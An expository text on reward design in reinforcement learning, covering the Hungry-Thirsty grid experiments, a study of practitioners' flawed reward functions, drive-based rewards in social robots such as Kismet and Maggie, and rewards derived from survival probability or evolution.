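Dulberg and colleagues' agents had four needs that were all alike, so equal weights were the obvious choice. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, the designer cares about only one of two needs, and the other matters because it interferes with the first. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced this small simulated world in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to study which rewards best serve a designer's goal. A reward function in this world has only four numbers, so a computer can test thousands of them, and researchers can compare the results with reward functions that experts write by hand.

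### A score that ignores thirst

The world is a 6 × 6 grid. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions are random for each new agent but stay fixed for its life of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating ends its hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it has to keep travelling between the two corners. Its score counts only the steps on which it is not hungry.

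The agent learns Q-values from a reward that depends on its hunger and thirst but not on its position. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with four values between −1 and 1. For each, they simulated many lives, with food and water in different corners, and averaged the scores. They also tried several learning and exploration rates and kept the best result.

| Agent's state | Score per step | Best reward found |
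|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Rewarding the agent only for being fed, as the score does, worked very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because such a reward is never negative. The agent starts with Q-values close to zero, so a small penalty for hunger makes every action it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which pushes it to explore.

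Penalising hunger helped, but many other reward functions did better, and all of these also penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty. The best extra penalty was 0.04, and the score fell quickly for larger or smaller values. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but the agent then ate too little.

### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

A thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile at once. An agent rewarded only for eating also has a reason to drink, but to discover it, the agent must find the food, get thirsty, find the water and return, and then learn to value every step of the trip.

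Singh and colleagues distinguish the fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life and expresses the designer's goal, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. Designers often treat the two as one. The optimal reward function produces the highest average fitness for a given learner and range of environments. It can never do worse than a reward that copies the fitness function, because that copy is one of the candidates.

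Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a reward based only on fitness would lead to the best policy, given enough time, a suitable learner and an unchanging world. But fitness covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. They think a major function of additional rewards is to make up for the agent's limitations.

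One of their experiments shows how much the best reward function can differ from fitness. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and can see a worm only when it is in the same cell. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans as if its current observation contained everything it needs to know. When only eating is rewarded, it usually gets stuck and does worse than a bird that moves at random. The best reward function gives most of its weight to actions the bird has not taken recently, which keeps the bird searching. Potential-based shaping could not have the same lasting effect, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

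Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with backgammon, where a learner comes to value an early move that helps it win much later. Evolution can produce a reward function that itself rewards such steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that evolved reward functions often include means as well as ends because this speeds up learning.

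A search like this reduces guesswork, but the designer must still provide a score, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and the computing time. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), most existing search methods also have difficulty rewarding the agent for drinking, because the score depends on eating.

### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

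Most designers work by trial and error rather than systematic search. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function. To see what trial and error leads to, they asked 30 people to write rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty domain.

The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each participant chose four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents while thinking aloud. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their final agents scored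 in the top ten. Each episode lasted 200 steps. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

A low score could have come from a bad reward or from poor learning. To separate the two, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had therefore written a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts.

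Participants could have used the score itself as the reward, with 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, and passed in every layout. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

Booth and colleagues found a common cause in the transcripts. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned values to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Participant P25 thought it worse to be thirsty than hungry and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

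Another participant, P23, chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of the two needs, and 1 for having neither. These rewards fail when food and water are far apart, even though their ranking seems sensible. At nine steps, the greatest distance between food and water in the 4 × 4 grid, an agent that travels back and forth earns about 0.39 per step on average, because it spends so long walking while hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.45. When the food is three steps away, travelling back and forth earns about 0.62, clearly more than staying. P23 had pointed out during the session that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty might stay at the water.

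### Would a drive function have helped?

The participants wrote rewards for being in a state, whereas drive-reduction reward depends on the change from one state to the next. But an agent with drive-reduction reward has the same best policy as one that loses points equal to its drive in each state it visits. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best policy, as long as the agent cannot end its life early.

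Subtracting 1 from each of P23's values gives an agent that loses 0.5 for being hungry, 0.5 for being thirsty and 1.05 for being both, which is a drive function with almost exactly equal weights. A designer could therefore give hunger and thirst equal weights, use the standard drive-reduction formula, and get an agent that stays at the water. P25's values also give a drive function, with nearly twice as much weight on thirst as on hunger.

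The next table shows how low the weight on thirst has to be when the weight on hunger is 1 and the drive is the sum of the two. It compares staying at the water, where the agent is thirsty for one step in eleven, with walking towards the food and turning back as soon as thirst returns. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes every move succeeds. The distances are the shortest and longest in Booth and colleagues' two grids.

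| Steps from water to food | Time fed when foraging | Time thirsty when foraging | Foraging is better if the weight on thirst is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 27% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 23% | 42% | 0.7 |
| 16 | 10% | 48% | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the agent forages in the first two layouts and stays at the water in the other two. Squaring the deviations doesn't change this, since each is either 0 or 1. Using straight-line distance from the setpoint does, because thirst then adds only √2 − 1 = 0.41 to the drive of an agent that is already hungry. The agent would then forage when the food is nine steps away, but not when it is 16 steps away.

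The best reward from the 2009 search is well within these limits, because its thirst penalty is 0.04 and eating raises the reward by at least 0.5. A designer who cares only about the score could also leave thirst out of the drive function. The best policy would then be right in every layout, but the agent would have to learn the value of water indirectly.

A drive function rules out some mistakes. Drive is lowest when both needs are met, so the designer cannot accidentally make a state with an unmet need more rewarding than one with none. The designer also has fewer numbers to choose. If the drive is a weighted sum, only the ratio of the two weights affects the best policy. The agent also cannot collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting thirsty and drinking.

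These restrictions exclude the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, in which a fed agent earns more when it is thirsty. Drive-reduction reward may also make exploration harder. A hungry agent that wanders without finding anything has a constant drive, so it gets a reward of 0 instead of the small penalty that made untried actions look better in the 2009 experiment.

A learner can also repeat a cycle that does not benefit it overall. Without the action that reset all the needs, some of Metoyer's agents kept dropping a key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved their need to grasp something. No agent did this when the needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at one of the faster growth rates. At the fastest rate, the agents that did this ended with a negative total from their needs, because the other two needs went unmet.

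### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and work badly with another, which they call overfitting. They left out some reward functions they judged obviously wrong and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196. They ranked the rewards by the agents' scores and repeated this with different settings. The measure they used to compare rankings is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was only 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings for two different learning rates.

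Some of this disagreement could be noise, since each score was an average over only ten training runs. But the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it scored at least four times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

In the 2009 search, a thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' agents, which learned during a single long life, but it does not help every learner in this domain. With a discount factor of 0.99, Booth and colleagues' best reward was −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, whether or not the agent was thirsty. Among 107 of the participants' own reward functions, a plain copy of the score worked best for two of the four algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation.

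Participants overfitted their rewards too. Twenty-two had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had already tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With a variant of the deep Q-network, one participant's discarded reward led to about 28 fed steps per episode, while the submitted one led to about one fed step every five episodes.

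The 68 per cent figure is less worrying than the 53 per cent. A difference of only four fed steps per 200-step episode was enough to count as overfitting, and the test did not account for which algorithm the participant had chosen. Since the task was to train the best possible agent, it made sense to tune the reward to one algorithm. That becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare the two algorithms. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular learner, which is close to Singh and colleagues' distinction between fitness and reward.

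Homeostatic rewards can have the same problem. Metoyer trained agents on one drive-reduction reward with and without a common step that rescales the learning signal. Nine of 20 agents developed the key-dropping habit with this step, and none did without it.

### Ranking behaviours instead of states

Experts still commonly design reward functions by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). Recent studies have tested whether feedback can make this method more reliable.

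Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, returned to the 4 × 4 Hungry-Thirsty grid in a study of 11 practitioners. Participants saw 12 recorded runs ranked by the task's score and had to pick the better of two reward functions. The functions came from Booth and colleagues' data, some of them rescaled. With only this information, participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of them did no better than chance. In another part of the study, the same people also saw, for each reward function, a number between −1 and 1 measuring how well its ranking of the runs matched the given one, and they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time.

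Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the agreement score after every change. Agents trained with their final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the five participants without the score. The groups were very small, and the 20 per cent average and its reported standard error of 20 points would result if one person's agents always succeeded and the other four people's never did. The score saved participants little work. Those who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

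These studies support Booth and colleagues' finding that people with training in reinforcement learning often misjudge what a reward will do. It is less certain how often designers of homeostatic robots would make the same mistakes. Booth and colleagues studied only one domain, most participants were students, and nobody had more than an hour for the task. An agreed score also made the domain unusually simple. A household robot has no such score for weighing battery charge against motor temperature.

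P23's ranking of the four states looked reasonable, but comparing two whole runs would have revealed the mistake. In the layout where food and water are far apart, P23's reward gives a higher total to a run spent at the water than to a run with regular meals. A designer can also check a drive function before training by ranking several runs and calculating whether the drive function gives the same ranking.

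## Social robots with emotion-like drives: which variables to regulate

The designer of a robot companion has to choose its needs, whereas the Hungry-Thirsty domain comes with hunger and thirst, and whoever writes its reward has to weigh one against the other. Battery charge is an obvious candidate, but a robot that regulates only its charge has no reason to approach anyone. Researchers have therefore given social robots needs for company, fun or quiet, which correspond to nothing in the hardware. They call the deviation of a single variable from its setpoint a "drive", so one robot can have several.

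### Kismet's need for company

Kismet was a robot head at MIT with movable eyebrows and ears, and cameras for eyes. In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, Breazeal (1998) wanted people to interact with the robot roughly as a caretaker does with an infant. Each of its drives was a number with fixed positive and negative limits and an acceptable range in the middle. A large positive value meant too little stimulation, and a large negative value meant too much.

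| Drive | Drifts towards | Opposite extreme | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | lonely | asocial | face-to-face play with a person |
| Stimulation | bored | confused | play with toys or with its own voice |
| Fatigue | exhausted | none described | sleep |

The 1998 version also had a security drive, which drifted when everything went as the robot expected and moved back when something surprised it.

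Every drive, behaviour and emotion in Kismet was a small unit that added up its weighted inputs and became active above a threshold. As the social drive drifted towards "lonely", it passed more activation to the behaviour of playing with people. That behaviour could start only if a person was there, and while active it pushed the drive back towards the acceptable range. A person who moved too much or came too close could push the drive past that range to the asocial side.

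The drives also fed eight emotion units, each with its own facial expression. A drive within its range raised happiness or interest, and one outside it raised anger, disgust or sadness. The same game could therefore produce a happy face when all the drives were in range and an angry one when the robot was exhausted, because playing kept it from sleeping. Breazeal intended people to use these expressions to decide whether to continue, try something else or back off.

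She chose the drives for the kind of interaction they would produce. For example, the robot's head would have kept running without the social or stimulation drive, but the social drive directed it towards people, and the stimulation drive moved towards "bored" when a game became predictable, which encouraged the person to vary it. The drives were in balance when the surroundings gave the robot plenty to learn without overwhelming it.

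Kismet's drives selected its behaviour but were not a reward it learned from. Breazeal built the links between drives and behaviours herself and left learning to later papers. If a drive reached an extreme and nobody helped, the robot went to sleep, which restored all its drives at once. That is a sensible safeguard in a robot that doesn't learn. But Metoyer's agents usually failed at their task once they had an action that reset all their needs, and a Kismet trained on drive reduction might likewise have come to rely on sleep instead of people.

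In the early experiments, a person supplied the robot's input by moving sliders on a screen. The results show that the drives and expressions responded to each other as Breazeal intended, but not that people who meet the robot will read its face correctly and adjust their behavior.

### Maggie's wellbeing score

Malfaz, Salichs and their colleagues in Madrid turned drives of this kind into a reward. Their robot Maggie moves on wheels, recognises people, and can operate a music player by infrared. Its wellbeing is

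wellbeing = ideal wellbeing − (α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …)

Each D is a drive, which is zero when the need is satisfied, and each α is a weight. Malfaz, Castro-González and colleagues call the weights "personality factors" in *A biologically inspired architecture for an autonomous and social robot* (2011). The reward for an action is the wellbeing after it minus the wellbeing before it, so the ideal value cancels out. This leaves drive-reduction reward for a weighted sum of deviations, with both exponents at 1.

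The group defines happiness as a rise in wellbeing and sadness as a fall. A robot with many unmet needs is therefore happy when one of them eases. In this system the two emotions are names for positive and negative reward, and the robot would learn the same things without the names.

In the group's earlier tests with virtual agents, average wellbeing was 98.7 out of 100 when the reward was the change in wellbeing, and 73.9 when it was the level of wellbeing. In principle, the same policy is best under both rewards if an agent lives indefinitely. But these agents could observe only which of their needs was strongest. When they were rewarded for the level, the reward for drinking also depended on how hungry they were, which they could not observe. When they were rewarded for the change, steady hunger cancelled out, which probably made the effect of drinking easier to learn.

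Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2014), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, describe a version of Maggie with four needs.

| Drive | What raises it | What satisfies it | Pause before it rises again | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | the battery running down | recharging | none | 20 |
| Loneliness | time | friendly contact with a person | 60 seconds | 17.8 |
| Boredom | time | dancing to music | 30 seconds | 17.7 |
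| Calm | time while music plays | stopping the music | 30 seconds | 17.6 |

The personality factors that weight the robot's four needs are all set to 1, and the designers set its priorities through how fast each need rises. Loneliness rises fastest because they wanted interaction with people to be the robot's main behaviour. Boredom comes next because they thought a robot having fun would be more attractive than a passive one.

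Another set of numbers determines which need the robot attends to. Drives below 10 don't count. The robot adds 2 to each remaining drive if something relevant is present, such as music for boredom or a person for loneliness, and the drive with the highest total becomes the dominant motivation. With loneliness at 15 and boredom at 14, loneliness dominates in a quiet room. If music is playing and no one else is there, boredom's total rises to 16 and it dominates instead. The robot learns separate action values for each dominant motivation, so these bonuses can change what it does even though they are not part of the reward.

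The designers also chose what each action does to the drives, and Malfaz and colleagues acknowledge that they could have picked other values. For an invented need, choosing these effects is very close to writing a task reward. Suppose boredom rises by 1 each minute and dancing sets it to 0. The robot then loses a point for every minute without a dance, and a dance after 12 minutes earns 12 points. A designer could get the same rewards from a timer and a rule that gives points for dancing, without mentioning boredom. Energy is different because it follows the measured battery level, and the robot stops if the battery gets too low.

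This version of Maggie has more than 20 hand-set numbers for its drives and the effects of its actions, not counting the learning algorithm's settings.

### What Maggie learned

The first version of the system on the robot did not learn. Malfaz and colleagues set 40 action values by hand, such as 10 for playing with a person when the social motivation dominated and 1 when the battery was low. In *Learning the Selection of Actions for an Autonomous Social Robot*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2011) had the robot learn such values instead. The robot, Maggie, had three drives (energy, boredom and calm) and could use a CD player, the music and a charging station. It started with the same value for every action and learned for six hours.

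The robot learned a sequence that nobody had programmed. When boredom dominated and no music was playing, it would most likely go to the player, start a CD and dance. Only dancing relieved boredom, so the two earlier steps gained their value by leading to it. This saved the designers from having to reward the robot for approaching the player or pressing "play".

The robot's wellbeing was modestly higher after learning than during it. The average rose from 10.26 to 11.08, where 20 was ideal, and the share of time in the range the researchers considered secure rose from 55 to 69 per cent. The robot chose its actions almost at random during learning, so this is a weak baseline. Comparing it with a hand-written table like the earlier one would have been a tougher test.

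The researchers also kept some randomness in Maggie's choices after it had learned, because they did not want a social robot with a monotonous routine. They accepted that this would lower its wellbeing. Their reward therefore left out the variety they wanted from the robot.

Learning on a real robot in six hours also required a simplification. With ten objects that could each be in 16 states, the robot would face over a trillion combinations. Castro-González and colleagues let it learn about each object separately, which left 160 states for each dominant motivation, and added a correction for side effects, such as leaving the charger to reach the player. *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations* (Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues, 2014) later compared this method with ordinary Q-learning on Maggie, in a laboratory where the robot could also interact with people.

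### Fear without a need

Fear does not fit easily into the wellbeing scheme because it does not correspond to a shortage of anything. Castro-González and colleagues make it a motivation with no underlying need. When Maggie recognises a dangerous situation, fear jumps to 19.9. Only the motivation from a very low battery, which can reach 20, can then take priority.

They handle fear separately because Q-values are averages. If a person is usually friendly but occasionally harms the robot, the value of that person's company can remain high. For example, one neighbour of the group's virtual agents kicked them 5 per cent of the time and otherwise greeted them or gave them something, which removed their loneliness. A kick raised a drive called weakness by 20 and loneliness by 1.

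To detect danger, an agent recorded its worst result while standing next to each neighbour and doing nothing, so that its own actions could not be the cause. If that result was below −4, the agent treated the neighbour as dangerous and its fear rose to 5. Moving away brought fear back to 0, which earned 5 points. In a test of 5,000 steps, agents with this mechanism interacted with the dangerous neighbour 4 times and with another neighbour 376 times. Agents without it interacted with the dangerous neighbour 214 times and with the other 326 times.

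The designers made running away worth 5 points rather than programming the agents to do it. They needed this rule partly because of the shape of their drive function. If an agent's loneliness is 3 and its weakness is 0, meeting the dangerous neighbour raises its wellbeing by an average of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 21 = 1.8, so the meeting is worthwhile. With squared drives, the same meeting would lower wellbeing by about 12 on average, because a single kick adds 400 to the weakness term. A more steeply curved drive function might have made the agents cautious without a separate treatment of fear.

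### A reward that depends on scarcity

*Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013) changed the reward formula as well as the needs. Its simulated agents regulated nutrition, stamina and restlessness by eating, resting and interacting with objects. Nutrition and stamina had fatal limits, while restlessness had none and served to make the agents interact with objects. "Hedonic value" is how good an outcome is for the agent in its present state. For example, a meal is more pleasant on an empty stomach.

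For a single drive, their reward is

reward = (old drive − new drive) / new drive × 1 / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the rate at which the agent comes across objects. The researchers set it by hand to 0.9 in an ideal environment, 0.3 in an abundant one and 0.1 in a scarce one.

Dividing by the drive after each change makes the same reduction earn more as the agent gets closer to its setpoint. Leaving λ aside, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.125, and a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 earns 0.5. A squared drive does the opposite, making relief more urgent far from the setpoint. The division also removes the protection against loops that ordinary drive-reduction reward provides. An agent that goes from 0.3 to 0.2 gains 0.5 but loses only 0.33 when it goes back, so each round trip earns 0.17.

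The agents learned to meet their own needs. Over 20 runs in each environment, by the end they took an average of 11 actions to satisfy all their needs in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one. In the ideal environment, they chose the action for their most urgent need 72 per cent of the time, even though a fifth of their choices were random. In the scarce environment, where each object had only one use, they mostly used whichever object was nearest.

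Cos and colleagues attribute this flexibility partly to the way their reward depends on the agent's state and surroundings. But the factor containing λ cannot have changed the best policy, because it is constant within each environment and so multiplies every reward by the same number. It could affect how fast the agents learn. One would expect different policies from the environments themselves, since holding out for food makes little sense when the next object may be far away.

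The study also has no control group with a simpler reward. Cos and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed reward for eating would behave like a compulsive glutton, which is plausible given how badly a plain food reward worked for the two-nutrient animal. But they concede that agents can learn good policies from fixed rewards too. Their experiments show that agents can learn from hedonic value, but not how much this improves on ordinary drive reduction.

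### Three tests for including a variable

A designer who is considering a new internal variable can put it to three tests.

1. Does the agent fail without it? A variable passes if the agent stops working when the variable goes too far from its setpoint.
2. Can the agent sense the variable and affect it?
3. Does the designer want the behaviour that the variable produces?

| Variable | Agent fails without it | Agent can sense and affect it | Designer wants the behaviour |
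|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (Maggie) | yes | yes | yes |
| Boredom (Maggie) | no | yes | yes |
| Loneliness (Maggie) | no | only if someone is there | yes |
| Social drive (Kismet) | no | only if someone is there | yes |
| Nutrition (Cos and colleagues) | yes, by a rule of the simulation | yes | yes |
| Restlessness (Cos and colleagues) | no | yes | yes |

The last column has the same answer in every row, so it cannot distinguish a need from a task. A designer who includes a variable only for the behaviour it produces is specifying a task, even if the variable is called a need. Wanting a sociable robot is fine, but the designer then has to do the usual reward engineering, including deciding how often the robot should seek company and checking that it doesn't pester people.

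Failure has to mean that the agent breaks down, not that it falls short of its designer's goals. Otherwise, a cleaning robot would fail whenever the floor was dirty, and a clean floor would count as one of its bodily needs. Variables tied to survival meet this standard most clearly.

A defender of social drives could answer that an infant depends on attention, and that people may switch off or neglect a robot that bores them, so loneliness would signal a real danger. The argument is reasonable for a robot that relies on its users for charging and repairs, but weaker for Maggie, which could charge itself and belonged to a research laboratory. The designer would also have to show that robots with less company get less care, and base the setpoint on that evidence.

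Kismet's fatigue drive is a more promising case. Breazeal planned for the robot to use sleep to consolidate what it had learned. If its memory would otherwise fill up, fatigue could measure a real limit on the robot, as battery charge does. The 1998 robot did not learn, so it had nothing to consolidate yet.

Even when a variable is well chosen, it matters whether the agent can affect it. If Maggie spends a night alone in a silent room, loneliness stops rising at 17.8 and boredom at 17.7. Loneliness then remains the dominant motivation until the battery runs low, although there is nobody to talk to. Since it has stopped changing, it gives no further reward or penalty. The robot can still learn that dancing brings reward in this situation, but loneliness no longer guides it as it should.

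Recent work from Maggie's laboratory also aims at an effect on people. In *A Robot Companion with Adaptive Object Preferences and Emotional Responses* (2025), Maroto-Gómez, Álvarez-Arias and colleagues reported that these two features make interaction with a robot more natural. That is a good reason to build them into a companion, because it serves the designer's goal. But naturalness is about how people experience the robot, so it doesn't show that a drive meets a need of the robot's own.

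### Can the same drives be used again?

Advocates of such drives can accept all this and still argue that a drive is a better kind of task specification because it applies in many situations. A loneliness drive can motivate a robot to find someone in a kitchen, a corridor or a hospital ward, without a separate reward for each place. Maggie's history offers some support for this, since the laboratory kept the boredom and energy drives when it replaced a television with a CD player, and the robot could learn new ways to satisfy them.

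However, the drives did not carry over entirely unchanged. With the television, playing music was enough to satisfy boredom, but with the CD player the robot had to dance. Each new object or activity needs an entry specifying which drives it affects and by how much, and only the designer can supply that entry for an invented need. By contrast, when Maggie plugs into a different charger, the battery level rises without anyone writing a rule.

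A simple task reward, such as one point for each conversation, can also be reused in a kitchen or a hospital ward, and a learner could work out how to reach people there. But a robot with this fixed reward has as much reason to start its tenth conversation in an hour as its first. A loneliness drive gives the robot a reason to stop, because loneliness falls to zero after friendly contact and doesn't rise again for a minute. During that minute, boredom and energy can determine what the robot does, so the designer doesn't have to write a timetable for every combination of activities.

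The growth rates still determine roughly how often the robot does each activity, and the right rates may differ from place to place. Someone who lives alone might enjoy a robot that seeks company every few minutes, while the staff of a busy ward would probably want it to wait much longer. A fair test of reuse would be to move a trained robot from one such place to the other and let it relearn its actions, with every setpoint, weight and growth rate unchanged.

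## Setpoints taken from survival, evolution or experience

Maggie's designers chose its weights, its growth rates and the effects of its actions by hand, to get the behaviour they wanted. Other researchers have tried to derive an agent's needs from its chance of staying alive, from natural selection or from its own past, rather than from the designer's wishes.

### Reward from the chance of survival

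*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives the reward from the probability that the agent stays alive for a given number of steps. Nearly all earlier research on surviving agents used hand-made rewards, and maximising them did not guarantee survival.

Let p(s) be the chance of surviving one step in state s. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and s₂ survives all three steps with probability p(s₀) × p(s₁) × p(s₂). Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, and the logarithm turns this product into one:

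ln(p(s₀) × p(s₁) × p(s₂)) = ln p(s₀) + ln p(s₁) + ln p(s₂)

If the reward at each step is ln p(s), the path with the most reward is the path the agent is most likely to survive. The reward is 0 where survival is certain and negative everywhere else.

Chance complicates this, because one policy can lead to many paths. The true chance of survival is the average of the products over these paths, while the agent maximises the average of their logarithms. That average can never exceed the logarithm of the true chance of survival, so the agent maximises a lower bound. The gap is largest when the paths that survivors take differ most from the paths that the policy usually produces. This gap can change which policy looks best, as in this example, where good and bad luck are equally likely.

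| Policy | Survival with good luck | Survival with bad luck | True chance of survival | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| Gamble | 90% | 20% | 55% | −0.86 |

The gamble gives the better chance of survival, but Yoshida's reward makes an agent more cautious than survival alone requires, so the agent prefers the steady policy.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine cells that contained food and poison. The agent could move or eat, and at first it did not know which object was which. Its battery started at 60 per cent, lost 1 point per step and gained 5 points from each portion of food. The chance of surviving a step was

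exp(−(charge − 60)² / 1000)

and eating poison halved it. Agents that acted at random survived for a median of no more than 25 steps. The trained agents lived longer, kept their charge near 60 per cent, and ate a median of zero portions of poison. They learned this without ever receiving a positive reward for food.

Taking the logarithm of the survival curve gives the reward:

reward = −(charge − 60)² / 1000, minus another 0.69 after eating poison

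This is a squared drive with a minus sign. Its setpoint is 60, its weight is 1/1000, and poison is as bad as being about 26 points from the setpoint. The general formula contains none of these numbers because they are all in the survival curve, which Yoshida wrote by hand.

| Charge | Chance of surviving the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% or 70% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 30% or 90% | 41% | −0.9 |
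| 20% or 100% | 20% | −1.6 |
| 0% | 3% | −3.6 |

In this experiment, a full battery is as deadly to an agent as one at 20 per cent. An agent that never ate would probably be dead by the time its charge fell to 47 per cent. No real battery behaves like this, so the experiment shows that agents can learn from the reward, but not that the setpoint came from survival.

A reward that is never positive can also make an early death attractive, as in the earlier example of an agent that was bad at finding food. The derivation avoids this problem by summing the logarithms over a path of fixed length, as if the agent always lived to the end. The experiment weakened this protection by ending each episode when the agent died, but the agents still learned to survive.

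In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) extended the method to environments with visual input and presented it as a successor to Ashby's homeostats, machines that stabilised their essential variables by trying random settings. That process takes too long when there are many settings. With one reward formula, Yoshida's agents again learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their variables stable.

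### What a fragile body can settle

The survival reward would save a designer much more work if the survival curve came from measurements. Suppose records from many robots showed that a motor at 70 °C has a 2 per cent chance of burning out within an hour, and that a robot with 10 per cent charge has a 5 per cent chance of running flat in that time. If the two failures are independent, the rewards are ln 0.98 = −0.020 for the hot motor and ln 0.95 = −0.051 for the low battery. Low charge then counts for about two and a half times as much as heat, without the designer having to choose a weight. Measuring the temperature in Fahrenheit wouldn't change the reward, because the chance of failure would be the same. If motors fail equally rarely at all temperatures between 20 and 50 °C, the designer doesn't have to choose an ideal temperature either.

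The best case for needs that come from a real body is that damage to the body is a problem for the robot whatever its designer thinks. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made the more general argument in 2019, when they proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials with many sensors, so that a robot would have something at stake in what it did. A tear in the robot's skin would matter to its functioning, whereas a number in a program can take any value without consequences for the program.

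A fragile body gives its needs a basis that Maggie's boredom lacks, but somebody still has to decide what counts as death. The example above treats a flat battery and a burnt-out motor as equally final, although the battery only needs recharging and the motor has to be replaced. Under that definition, the robot should accept a 4 per cent risk of burning out its motor to avoid a 5 per cent risk of running flat, which few owners would want. The designer could leave flat batteries out of the definition or count each one as a tenth of a death, but that tenth would be a weight the designer had chosen.

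The designer also influences how the body fails. A robot with thicker skin or better cooling has fewer needs, and engineers normally try to remove as many needs as they can. A designer who follows Man and Damasio has to make the robot more fragile than necessary and choose where it is fragile. In a simulation the designer has even more control, because the body fails only under the conditions written in the code.

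Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, rely even more on avoiding death. They object that researchers who build curious agents have decided on the agents' behalf that novelty is good. Their proposed "mortal agent" has a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, and its only goal is to keep its internal state within bounds. They hypothesise that curiosity and a model of the world would emerge because both help the agent stay alive. The idea is attractive because it would replace several hand-written motives with one. But they report no experiment that tests it, and the bounds would still need a source.

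Yoshida (2025) later returned to a setpoint chosen by hand, in a study of agents that look for food in a changing environment. The agent picks one of three options, and the right one gives food 90 per cent of the time. Its energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 with each meal. Its setpoint is 0, and the fall in its squared drive is multiplied by 100. The rates of energy loss and gain require the agent to find food on nearly half of all steps.

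### Letting selection choose

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set both animals' setpoints and the exponents of their drive function. If so, the values that suited an animal's surroundings would have spread because animals with them left more offspring. A robot designer could imitate this by simulating many agents with different parameters and copying the successful ones with small random changes.

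Suppose such a process has to choose a setpoint for a small bird's fat. The bird needs 5 units to survive a normal night and 10 to survive a harsh one. Fat also slows it, so each unit lowers its chance of escaping predators that day by 1 percentage point.

| Harsh nights | Daily survival with a setpoint of 5 | Daily survival with a setpoint of 10 | Setpoint that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
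| 1 in 10 | 85.5% | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 93.1% | 90% | 5 |

Whoever programs the weather determines whether a setpoint of 5 or 10 evolves, even though nobody has to specify either number. If harsh nights become rarer than about 1 in 19, the favoured setpoint falls from 10 to 5.

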